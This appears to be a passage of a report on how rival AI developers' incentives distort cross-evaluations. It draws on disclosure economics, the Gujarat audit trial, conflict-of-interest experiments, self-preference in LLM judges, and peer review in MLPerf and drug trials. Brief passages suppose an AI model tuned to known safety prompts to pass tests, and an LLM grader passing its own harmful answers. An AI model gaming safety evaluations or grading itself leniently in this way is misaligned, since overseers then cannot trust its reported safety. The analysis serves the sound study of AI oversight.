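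The result changes if each company can test its competitor's drug. Company 1 raises its share from 25% to 40% by revealing the truth about drug 2, and company 2 has the same reason to reveal the truth about drug 1, so full information is a stable outcome. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that collusion cannot produce more information than competition if each firm could, on its own, add any evidence that the firms could produce together. A joint venture to coordinate the trials therefore cannot leave patients better informed when each company can test both drugs, though it sometimes does when each can test only its own.

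AI developers can test each other's released models through an API, and for such tests the theory favours separate testing and publication over a coordinated report. But Anthropic could not use tests that needed o3's private reasoning, and developers cannot normally test a rival's unreleased models. Where evidence is this hard to get from outside, the public could learn more from an agreement between developers than from competition, which is a good argument for assessments like METR's of four developers.

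The drug example leaves out mistakes, so it omits the benefit of rivals correcting each other's errors before publishing. It also assumes that testing is free and that the companies commit to publishing before they know the results. In the 2025 exercise, however, Anthropic and OpenAI could see their results before deciding what to publish.

Adding an informant can even backfire. Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosure is costly, each informant discloses less if others disclose more, and the reader can end up worse off even if the informants have opposed interests. The earlier case, in which publishing costs 10 points and developers with scores below 20 stay silent, shows how. Suppose an outside tester publishes a developer's true score half the time, whatever the score is. A developer with 30 now has less reason to give up 10 points, because the tester may publish its score anyway.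 The break-even score rises to 40. A developer with that score gets 30 after the cost of publishing, and silence also gives it 30 on average, since half the time the tester reveals the 40 and half the time readers assume the 20 they expect from a silent developer. A fifth of developers still end up without a published score, but readers now know only that a missing score is below 40, when previously they knew it was below 20.

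The effect reverses when a company loses more by hiding information than by publishing it. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A company with bad news expects a second informant to bring readers closer to the truth, so it gains less by hiding the news and has more reason to avoid the penalty. Penalties for concealment and tests by rivals should therefore reinforce each other, but the tests may achieve much less if the main harm to a company comes from revealing trade secrets.

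### Evaluators that developers choose or pay

An independent certifier may not solve these problems, because it also has interests. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, finds that, in a class of markets, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay a dollar for each point they expect, and they assume that any developer without a certificate scored zero. If the certifier publishes exact scores for a flat fee of $50, only developers with scores above 50 will pay. It earns an average of $25 per developer, the most it can earn from any flat fee. If it instead gives an identical certificate to everyone who pays, buyers value a certified developer at the average of $50. Every developer is then willing to pay almost that much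 to avoid being taken for a zero, so the certifier earns nearly twice as much, even though the certificate gives buyers no information about scores.

One would therefore expect a certifier that puts its income first to issue a simple pass or risk label, although a certifier might also choose one because customers find it easier to understand. If developers pay for the planned MLCommons assurance programme, people could suspect that it chose its simple risk label for the sake of income.

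Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model of credit ratings (*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, 2009), however, more competition among agencies makes published ratings more inflated. Each agency's estimate is right on average, but the company that issues a security sees several ratings and discloses only the best. As on Chatbot Arena, this selection makes the published scores too high.

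Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings inflation appeared only later. Skreta and Veldkamp propose that assets' growing complexity explains the delay. Agencies give similar ratings to simple assets, so issuers gain little by shopping around, but agencies disagree about complex ones. If three evaluators' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the three scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the excess is about 8.5 points, and with six evaluators instead of three it is nearly 13.

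AI safety evaluations probably resemble the complicated assets. Even Anthropic's two auditing agents disagreed in 2025 about whether o3 was safer than Claude. A developer that can commission several evaluators and publicise only one report could gain a lot from such disagreement. It would gain less if every evaluator announced each assignment at the start, because readers could count the missing reports.

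Skreta and Veldkamp find that the bias shrinks if investors commission the ratings, but warn that the market for information could then collapse. A reader who pays for a report cannot easily stop others from using it, so each reader may wait for someone else to pay. Evaluators such as METR and the British institute avoid this problem because donors and taxpayers fund them.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) drops the assumption that the agencies are honest. An agency in the model can inflate a rating to win the fee, at the risk of losing its reputation later. It is more tempted when many investors take ratings at face value, and in booms, when few failures expose a bad rating. Competition can make matters worse here too, because it gives issuers more opportunity to shop around. As a made-up example, if an inflated rating brings in $2 million and exposure would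 cost the agency $50 million in future business, inflation pays when the chance of exposure is below 4%.

AI evaluators that take no money from developers still depend on them for continued access, which gives them the same incentive to be lenient as a fee would. Lenient evaluations may also be exposed less often than in finance, where a default eventually reveals many bad ratings. A model with a dangerous capability can go for years without anyone misusing it, in which case nobody learns that the evaluator was too lenient.

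### A reputation that competitors share

Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, observes that outsiders often know little about an individual's record and judge the individual partly by the group's. Members gain more from behaving well when their group has a good reputation, because outsiders distrust even the honest members of a group with a bad one. Those members then have less reason to stay honest, so a scandal can harm newcomers long after the people responsible have left.

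Tirole's theory of how members behave also bears on whether they report one another. A developer that publishes a serious flaw in a rival's model may win some of the rival's customers, but it may also frighten other customers away from AI altogether or prompt regulation that it must obey too. If the harm to the developer outweighs the gain, it is better off keeping quiet.

An accident at one company would hurt the others, and keeping quiet about a competitor's safety problems does not prevent one. Developers therefore have a reason to press a careless competitor to fix its problems, if they can do so privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about vulnerabilities confidentially, which fits this pattern, although confidentiality also keeps attackers from learning about vulnerabilities that haven't been fixed.

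How much reputation competitors share depends on whether outsiders can tell them apart. When MLCommons published jailbreak results for 39 unnamed systems, readers could draw conclusions only about the industry, so the safest developers took some of the blame for the least safe. A developer that expects to do well should therefore want named results. Companies also have more reason to police one another when there are few of them. In an industry with six leading developers, each bears a good part of the damage from a scandal, while in one with hundreds, each could leave the policing to others.

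### How mutual leniency can last

Rivals that test each other repeatedly have another reason to hold back. Suppose that in each round, two developers each find a serious flaw in the other's model, and each either publishes the finding in full or softens it. A developer that publishes in full gains g, and its rival loses h. The loss is larger than the gain because some of the customers who leave the criticised developer go to a third company or give up on AI. This example uses invented values of g = 2 and h = 5.

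Suppose that publishing a finding about a rival adds 2 to a developer's own result and takes 5 from the rival's, while softening the finding changes neither. In a single round, each developer does better to publish whatever the other does. Both therefore publish and end up at 2 − 5 = −3, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both softened their findings.

Repetition can change this. Let d be the weight that a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. At d = 0.9, a loss of 10 in the next round counts as much as a loss of 9 now. The weight reflects both the developer's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Assume that once either developer publishes in full, both do so in every later round.

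1. Continued leniency is worth 0 in every round, so 0 in total.
2. A breach brings g now and g − h in each later round. The later rounds have a total weight of d + d² + d³ and so on, which equals d/(1 − d). The breach is therefore worth g + d(g − h)/(1 − d).
3. Leniency lasts if the breach is worth no more than 0. Multiplying by (1 − d) turns this condition into g − dh ≤ 0, or d ≥ g/h.

With g = 2 and h = 5, leniency can last if the weight on the next round is at least 0.4.

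Now suppose someone may later discover the flaw and show that the tester knew about it, so that the tester loses an average of e for each round in which it softened. Continued leniency is then worth −e per round, or −e/(1 − d) in total, and the tester will keep to it if this is at least the value of a breach. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) again gives −e ≥ g − dh, so the condition becomes d ≥ (g + e)/h.

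| Expected cost of exposure (e) | Lowest weight on the next round at which leniency can last |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 |

Leniency cannot last at e = 3, because it would require a weight of 1, meaning that the developer cares as much about every future round as about this one and is certain there will always be another. Each developer then loses as much by softening as by open criticism, 3 per round. If a developer would lose 10 from exposure, a 20% chance of exposure gives e = 2 and a 30% chance gives e = 3. Occasional independent back-checks could therefore be enough to end leniency, if exposure is really that damaging.

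The example also suggests a drawback to regular joint evaluations. Shared tools and a fixed schedule would make results easier to compare, as OpenAI hoped in 2025, but they would also make another round more likely, which would give developers more reason to stay on good terms. If developers put the chance of another round at only 30%, d cannot be above 0.3, and they could not sustain leniency even with no risk of exposure.

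An unspoken understanding between developers about safety findings is also unusually easy to police, because a developer can only break it in public, whereas members of a price cartel can cheat with secret discounts.

Exchanging results before publication, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, makes leniency even easier. In the example, a developer that sees a harsh draft can make its own report harsher in the same round. A breach then brings −3 immediately instead of 2, so leniency is the better choice for any e below 3, however little the developers care about the future. If the companies gave their first drafts to an outsider before the exchange, such changes would be visible later, and the companies could still correct mistakes.

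The difference between g and h matters as much as the weight on the future. If every customer one developer loses goes to the other, g equals h and the developers gain nothing from leniency. Milgrom and Roberts describe this case of fully opposed interests. A shared reputation favors leniency because bad publicity for the rival also does some damage to the publisher. If this reduces g to 1, the threshold without exposure falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

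Leniency may not happen, since full publication in every round is just as stable in the example. A developer that expects criticism anyway gains nothing by softening its own criticism. Nobody knows the real values of g, h and e, and they probably differ a lot between a minor jailbreak and evidence that a model could help to build a weapon.

### When a rival exaggerates

The disclosure models assume that buyers can check what they are told, which rules out lies. Safety findings leave more room for judgement. A tester can use a scaffold that suits only its own models, present the worst transcript as typical, or call a rare failure alarming, all without publishing a false number. If a developer gains 1 by exaggerating and loses 10 if it is convincingly rebutted, it benefits on average from exaggerating as long as the chance of such a rebuttal is below 10%.

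Exaggeration and leniency mislead readers in different ways. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw. A tester that reports all 20 flaws but also wrongly reports flaws in a quarter of the 80 sound models will publish 40 critical reports, only half of them correct. A tester that hides half of the flaws will publish 10 critical reports, all correct, and 90 favorable ones, of which 10 (about 11%) hide a flaw. Readers who suspect leniency should therefore give more weight to criticism than to praise, and readers who suspect exaggeration should do the opposite.

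Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no informant can obscure another's information with useless messages. A developer could do this by publishing fifty trivial complaints about a rival, since few readers would then find the serious ones.

When developers test each other repeatedly, the fear of retaliation that encourages leniency also discourages smears, because a developer that publishes an unfair attack can expect one in return. If the rival can never test back, the tester faces neither pressure, and readers depend more on its methods and on whether others can repeat its work.

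### Observations that would tell them apart

A single report rarely reveals whether the tester was lenient, unfair or honest, but the three would leave different traces over time.

| Observation | Leniency | Exaggeration | Honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent team retests the same version of the model | Finds worse problems | Finds milder problems | Finds about the same, with errors in both directions |
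| The tester also examines companies that do not test it in return | Harsher on them than on its partner | No gentler on them than on its partner | Same standard for all |
| The companies stop testing each other | Findings suddenly become harsher | Findings stay harsh or get harsher | No change in standard |
| Outsiders compare the first draft with the published report | Well-supported criticism has gone | Overstatements remain, unless the rival got them removed | Changes correct errors, whichever company they favour |

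Incompetence can be mistaken for leniency, since a poorly fitted scaffold, like Anthropic's in 2025, can hide dangerous behaviour. Home bias can likewise be mistaken for exaggeration. A retest therefore gives better evidence of motive if it also covers the tester's own models and those of a company the tester has no arrangement with. A tester that misses problems in all of them is probably incompetent rather than lenient.

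Anthropic could use its Petri tool to run the same scenarios again on OpenAI's 2025 models, without OpenAI evaluating Anthropic's models in return. If Anthropic then described the results much more harshly than before, that would suggest it had held back the first time, although better methods could also explain part of the change.

Any such comparison needs more than one or two cases. If an honest tester's mistakes are independent and equally likely to help or hurt the rival, two mistakes will point in the same direction half the time, while six will do so only about 3% of the time.

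## Experiments on evaluators with a stake in the result

Economic theory does not determine how strongly an incentive affects what evaluators report. An experiment can measure this by giving similar evaluators different stakes in the result and comparing their reports. The largest such experiment concerns factory pollution in India. Others used accountants, students and, more recently, AI models that grade other models.

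### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards on paper are that an audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and that the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

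In practice, plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 240 plants at random to keep the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

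1. The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

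Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some plants in the usual system, where auditors did not expect a check. Auditors there had reported that 7% of airborne particle readings exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures. An auditor who wanted a plant to pass without attracting attention would choose numbers in that range.

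The table shows the approximate share of readings within the limit for all pollutants together, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance (difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system thus removed about 80% of the false reports. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the reduction did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

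Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the usual system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. J-PAL, the research centre to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual system account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

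The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where a plant expected the regulator to act on them.

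The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every plant in the new system received all four. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail on their own. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked their readings. Back-checks would achieve less if plants could still choose an auditor known for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor would still cut corners if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

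Two findings provide some evidence about individual elements of the new system. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, while the usual system showed no such jump. Auditors in the usual system also became more accurate after a college had checked one of their plants. Both findings are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses began and the second finding is tentative.

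The reform also didn't solve the problem of missing reports. Each year, roughly 30% of plants in the new system submitted no audit, about the same share as in the usual system. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Even so, the regulator approved random allocation, a set fee and re-checks for wider use in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

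### Bias that evaluators do not notice

The false reports in Gujarat look deliberate, because the same firms reported more accurately when they had a reason to and the suspicious figures clustered just below the limit. But an evaluator can also give a distorted verdict in good faith, especially on questions that require judgement, such as whether a model's answer is harmful.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large US accounting firm five cases in which accounting rules allowed no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The cases were hypothetical and nobody had to defend a verdict to a client, so the effect could be larger under real pressure.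 The threat of lawsuits, also absent from the experiment, could make it smaller.

A second experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside. The 112 paid volunteers were put in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Despite this reward, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from the sale price, gave estimates that favoured their clients.

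The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these perceived effects account for only $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

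The type of payment and the closeness of the relationship with the client made no significant difference in these experiments. But the second experiment had only about nine agents in each combination of role and payment, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents may have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given in public. If a developer had already told the public that its models were the safest, its staff might likewise want to stay consistent with that claim.

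Deliberate and unconscious bias call for different remedies. A fine or the loss of future work can deter people who know they are misreporting, but evaluators who believe their verdicts see nothing to correct. For them it is more useful to remove their stake in the result, hide whose product they are judging, or set the scoring rules before they see any results. Back-checks can detect both kinds of bias because they compare findings and do not depend on motives.

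### Whether it helps to declare the interest

A less demanding remedy is to let evaluators keep their stake but make them declare it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiment, described in detail in Cain's thesis of the same title, 147 students either estimated the value of coins in jars or advised the estimators. The advisers could examine each jar closely, while the estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. The jars held $18.16 on average.

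| What earned the adviser more | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 | $5.25 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 | $5.14 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 | $6.69 |

Estimators who knew of the conflict seem to have relied somewhat less on the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned.

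The jars were an imperfect test because people tended to underestimate their contents, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, used four houses that had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000, and kept the same pairs together for four rounds. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict about $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict about $255,000. A later replication of the house experiment again found that advice was more biased with disclosure, but that disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates people made after receiving the advice.

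Other experiments have found that disclosure can reduce bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. In one, listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. In another, listeners could punish bad advice, and the third reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments often made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction is useful because declaring an interest is more likely to deter a provable lie than a slanted judgement. In another coin-jar experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy found that compulsory disclosure can worsen the problem even when advisers have a reputation to protect, and may be unnecessary when they compete for clients.

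Disclosing that OpenAI and Anthropic compete would add little to a cross-evaluation, because readers already know it. Disclosure is more informative when it covers ties that readers might miss, such as Gray Swan's sales to companies it ranks. Readers should know about these ties, but disclosing them is no reason to trust the findings more.

### Whether AI models favour their own answers

An automated grader has no financial or career stake in the result, but it may still score its own developer's models too generously. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that earlier studies often confused bias with a correct preference for the better answer. If a model's answers are always better than those of a much weaker model, it can choose its own every time and be right.

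Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese model family Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, presented in random order and without names. They compared the rank an answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. A good answer should do well with every judge, so quality alone should not create a gap between the two ranks.

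All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the gap was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

These figures may slightly understate self-preference, because the seven other judges always included a model from the same developer. The bias can arise simply because a model repeats the same error when it answers and when it grades. If a model wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it may recommend the drug and then mark that recommendation as correct. In a safety test, a model that fails to recognize a request as harmful could comply with it and then pass its own answer. The published score is too high in either case.

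Comparisons with human judgement also suggest that models favour related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of graders in several languages, measured how much more a judge preferred a related model than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most pairs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that every model family it tested favoured its own members, and the estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted for blind human verdicts. A developer therefore cannot get a neutral grader by using another of its own models.

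The size of the effect varies. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that judge text about images, GPT-4o showed relatively little self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one of its own captions full marks despite its errors, although most other judges scored that caption below their average.

### Whether hiding the name helps

The judges that Ansari and colleagues tested favoured their own answers even when they saw no names. Showing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding names may do so little partly because the writing style remains. A language model tends to assign a higher probability to text from its own model family. When *Who Judges Matters* adjusted for this, the family effect fell by 61%, but a significant part remained.

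Grading against a detailed list of criteria does not remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that a judge found about equally familiar, using a measure of self-preference in which a value above 1 indicates bias. Among the most familiar answers, the value was 1.48 on a programming test and 1.03 on a health test, so familiarity may explain nearly all of the effect in health and much less of it in programming.

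Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a factor by having models judge selections instead of written answers. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

This seems to conflict with the finding that names slightly weakened the bias, but Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that the work was its own, while Ansari and colleagues used product names, which a model may not connect with itself. Hiding the source is still sensible because it removes the effect of such labels with almost no effort, but it cannot make a grader neutral towards text in a familiar style.

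Most of these experiments concern quality, so the results may not hold for safety. SafePro, for example, found no such favouritism in its three judge models. Safety grading also has errors of a different kind, such as those OpenAI's jailbreak grader made in 2025.

### Applying the results to developers that test rivals

The Gujarat trial is most relevant to evaluators that a developer chooses and pays. Access to unreleased models could have a similar effect to a fee, but the trial did not test this. Its auditors also had a simpler task, since competent people who measure the same chimney a few days apart should usually get similar readings. Competent teams can disagree about an AI model because they use different prompts or scaffolds, so a back-check of a safety evaluation would need to repeat the original method closely before a difference could count as evidence of bias.

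AI also has far fewer evaluators to assign. At least 34 audit firms worked in the experiment each year, but only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Random assignment among three or four evaluators would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but the developer could more easily build a relationship with all of them.

A rival developer, unlike an ordinary auditor, has its own stake in the result. The closest parallel is the buyer's agent in the experiment by Moore and colleagues. Participants in that role undervalued the company even when paid for accuracy, which suggests that a developer's staff could sincerely judge a competitor's model too harshly. None of these experiments had two evaluators judge each other's work, so they don't show whether the prospect of retaliation would make the staff more lenient.

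No experiment appears to have tested AI developers' own employees either. Two companies could do so by asking staff to score the same transcripts for harmful behaviour, with each transcript randomly labelled as coming from one company's model or the other's. Any consistent difference between the labels would be bias, because the transcripts would be identical. If the effect were as large as among the accountants, 29% against 21%, the companies would need about 450 independent verdicts under each label for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is feasible, but verdicts from the same person are not fully independent, so the companies would need many staff as well as many transcripts.

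## Joint testing bodies and sponsored comparisons in other industries

For decades, companies in several other industries have tested one another's products or submitted to common tests. The closest match to AI is computing, where rivals check each other's results before publication. Assessments of drugs, chemical plants, nuclear power stations, bonds and car exhausts are less similar, but researchers have measured the bias in several of them.

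Researchers tend to study organisations that failed conspicuously or lasted a long time, and no complete list of the others exists, so these cases are not a random sample. They can show that an arrangement is workable or that a bias exists, but not how common either is.

### How computer makers check one another

In 1988 several makers of database systems founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), because each had been advertising speeds measured in its own way. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), founded the same year, writes tests for processors and servers. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, also runs MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware and software can train and run AI models. In all three, companies usually test their own systems under shared rules and others check the results.

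For the TPC's main benchmarks, a company hires a TPC-certified auditor to check that its system met the specification, for example that it keeps completed transactions after a power failure. The company pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, but no competitors read those factories' reports for mistakes. A company reporting a TPC result must also publish a full description of its hardware, software, settings and prices, and competitors can challenge the result.

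MLPerf uses the competitors themselves as reviewers. The rules that MLCommons applied in about 2024 set out a process of just under four weeks:

1. All companies hand in their results, code and logs by the same hour on a Friday. Half an hour later, everyone who submitted receives a summary of the results.
2. In the following week, each company must review at least one other company's submission. An objection must name the company that makes it, quote the lines of code at fault and cite the rule they break.
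3. In the next week, the companies respond and a review committee decides which objections are valid.
4. In the third week, companies finish their corrections, and the committee settles the scores.
5. In the fourth week, MLCommons publishes all the results at once, with a neutral press release.

MLCommons assigns reviewers in pairs of companies that submitted similar numbers of results. Every submitter can also inspect all the code, so two companies cannot protect each other through lenient reviews. If one of 20 companies commits a violation and each of the other 19 has an independent 10% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%. In a cross-evaluation between two developers, the chance would be 10%.

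If the committee cannot agree, the submitting companies vote openly, with one vote each, and may vote on their own submissions. MLCommons describes this as a "balance of interests" and not an attempt to avoid conflicts of interest. Officials who did not submit anything vote only to break a tie, and if none of them is willing to vote, a random number generator decides. The committee can overlook an error that changes performance by less than 2% and does not affect the ranking, which discourages companies from using trivial mistakes to disqualify a competitor.

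A company's code does not prove that it ran the test on the machine it described, so MLCommons' *MLPerf Audit Guidelines* tell auditors to compare the processors, memory, storage and network equipment with the description the company filed. Auditors also rerun the submitted code and check that the software is identical. The company must explain any discrepancy in writing.

Any MLCommons member can also object to a result after publication. A panel of at least four MLPerf chairs screens the objection and, if it has merit, appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest. The investigator's report is confidential.

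Outsiders cannot measure how much this system improves accuracy, because the objections, votes and decisions are confidential and MLCommons deletes the private files when it publishes the next comparable round. Companies continue to take part, and MLCommons still described MLPerf as peer-reviewed when it announced version 6.0 of the training results. This suggests competitors find the process tolerable, but a comparison of scores before and after review would be stronger evidence that it improves accuracy.

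### The Intel results that SPEC marked as invalid

Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that in February 2024 SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 published results for Intel processors and would publish no more results from the same version of Intel's compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can run.

The compiler had used advance knowledge of one test program's code and data to make that program run faster. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Accused of Inflating Over 2,600 CPU Benchmark Results*, SPEC said the method had "narrow applicability", so ordinary customers would have gained little from it.

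Club386's *Intel is accused of cheating its CPU performance but not by AMD* cites an estimate that this could have raised one of SPEC's overall scores by 9% and another by about 4%. The first score is a geometric mean of results from ten programs, so if only one program ran faster, it would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09 to the power of 10) to raise the score by 9%. The timings could all have been correct, but the result was misleading because the program no longer represented other software.

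TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* traces the discovery to an internal SPEC audit. SPEC's member companies review submissions before publication, but thousands of these results had passed review. Reviewers could see which compiler Intel had used, but perhaps couldn't easily tell what the compiler did with that one program. Customers had probably bought many of the processors by the time SPEC added the notes.

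Reviewers would find it even harder to spot an AI model tuned to a known set of safety prompts, because the tuning would leave no recognisable line of code. SPEC's response is still a useful example, because SPEC publicly corrected the record, named the affected results and explained why.

### What computer makers can leave out

Review before publication does little about results that a company never submits, so a company can enter only the tests on which it expects to do well. Suppose its system is fastest on three of eight tests and slowest on the other five. If it submits only the three, it ranks first in every published table in which it appears.

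MLPerf also lets companies withdraw some or all of their results until the Wednesday of the third week. By then they have had access to their competitors' results for 19 days, so a company that sees it is in last place can withdraw all of its results. The proceedings are confidential, so the public may never learn that it took part.

MLPerf is stricter about products not yet on sale. A company may publish a "preview" result, but it must submit the finished product to a later round and show equal or better performance. If it does not, MLCommons marks the preview as invalid. An AI evaluator could apply the same rule to a model it tests before release, because developers sometimes change a model between the test and the launch.

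Companies can also run an MLPerf test themselves and advertise the result without review, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to disclose that it is unverified. The rule for AILuminate's practice tests is stricter and bars anyone from publishing the results.

Testing computer speed differs from testing AI safety in three main ways. Speed is fairly easy to define, whereas competent people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Computer makers let competitors inspect the code behind a result, but AI developers are unlikely to show rivals the inner workings of an unreleased model. Makers of fast computers also gain when a test exposes a slow one, while AI developers may all prefer not to disclose a weakness that their models share.

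### Drug companies that test a competitor's product

A drug company that pays for a trial comparing its product with a competitor's is in much the same position as a developer that tests a rival's model. Each decides how to use the competitor's product in the test and has a commercial interest in the result.

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined company-funded comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They removed the drugs' names and doses from 30 trial abstracts and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. Of the 30 abstracts, 27 (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. The proportion was almost the same among the peer-reviewed abstracts, at 19 out of 21.

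Drug trials with different sponsors have reached opposite conclusions about the same two drugs. California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* reports that all five trials funded by Eli Lilly found its olanzapine better than Janssen's risperidone, while three of the four trials funded by Janssen found risperidone better. A company might honestly get results that favor its own drugs by funding only trials of drugs that really are better, but that cannot explain these opposite conclusions.

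Heres and colleagues looked for features of the trials that could have produced this pattern, and the most concrete was dosage. Research from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses caused more side effects without working better. Some trials nevertheless allowed up to 12 mg. Janssen used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials, but its competitors consistently used more. Trials against olanzapine often capped its dose at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

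The choice of patients can also bias a comparison. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it. If a trial admitted patients whom risperidone had already failed to help, the newer drug had an unfair advantage, yet few reports stated whether such patients were excluded. Some trials also set a low bar for calling two drugs equally effective. In two of them, a drug needed just over 60% of the competitor's effect. Reports often described in detail the results that favoured the sponsor, and put the others in a short sentence at the end or omitted them.

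Heres and colleagues caution that they did not prove any of these features changed a result. Most of the features were subtle, and the researchers did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead. They also found that industry trials were often better run than independent ones, many of which were too small to detect a difference.

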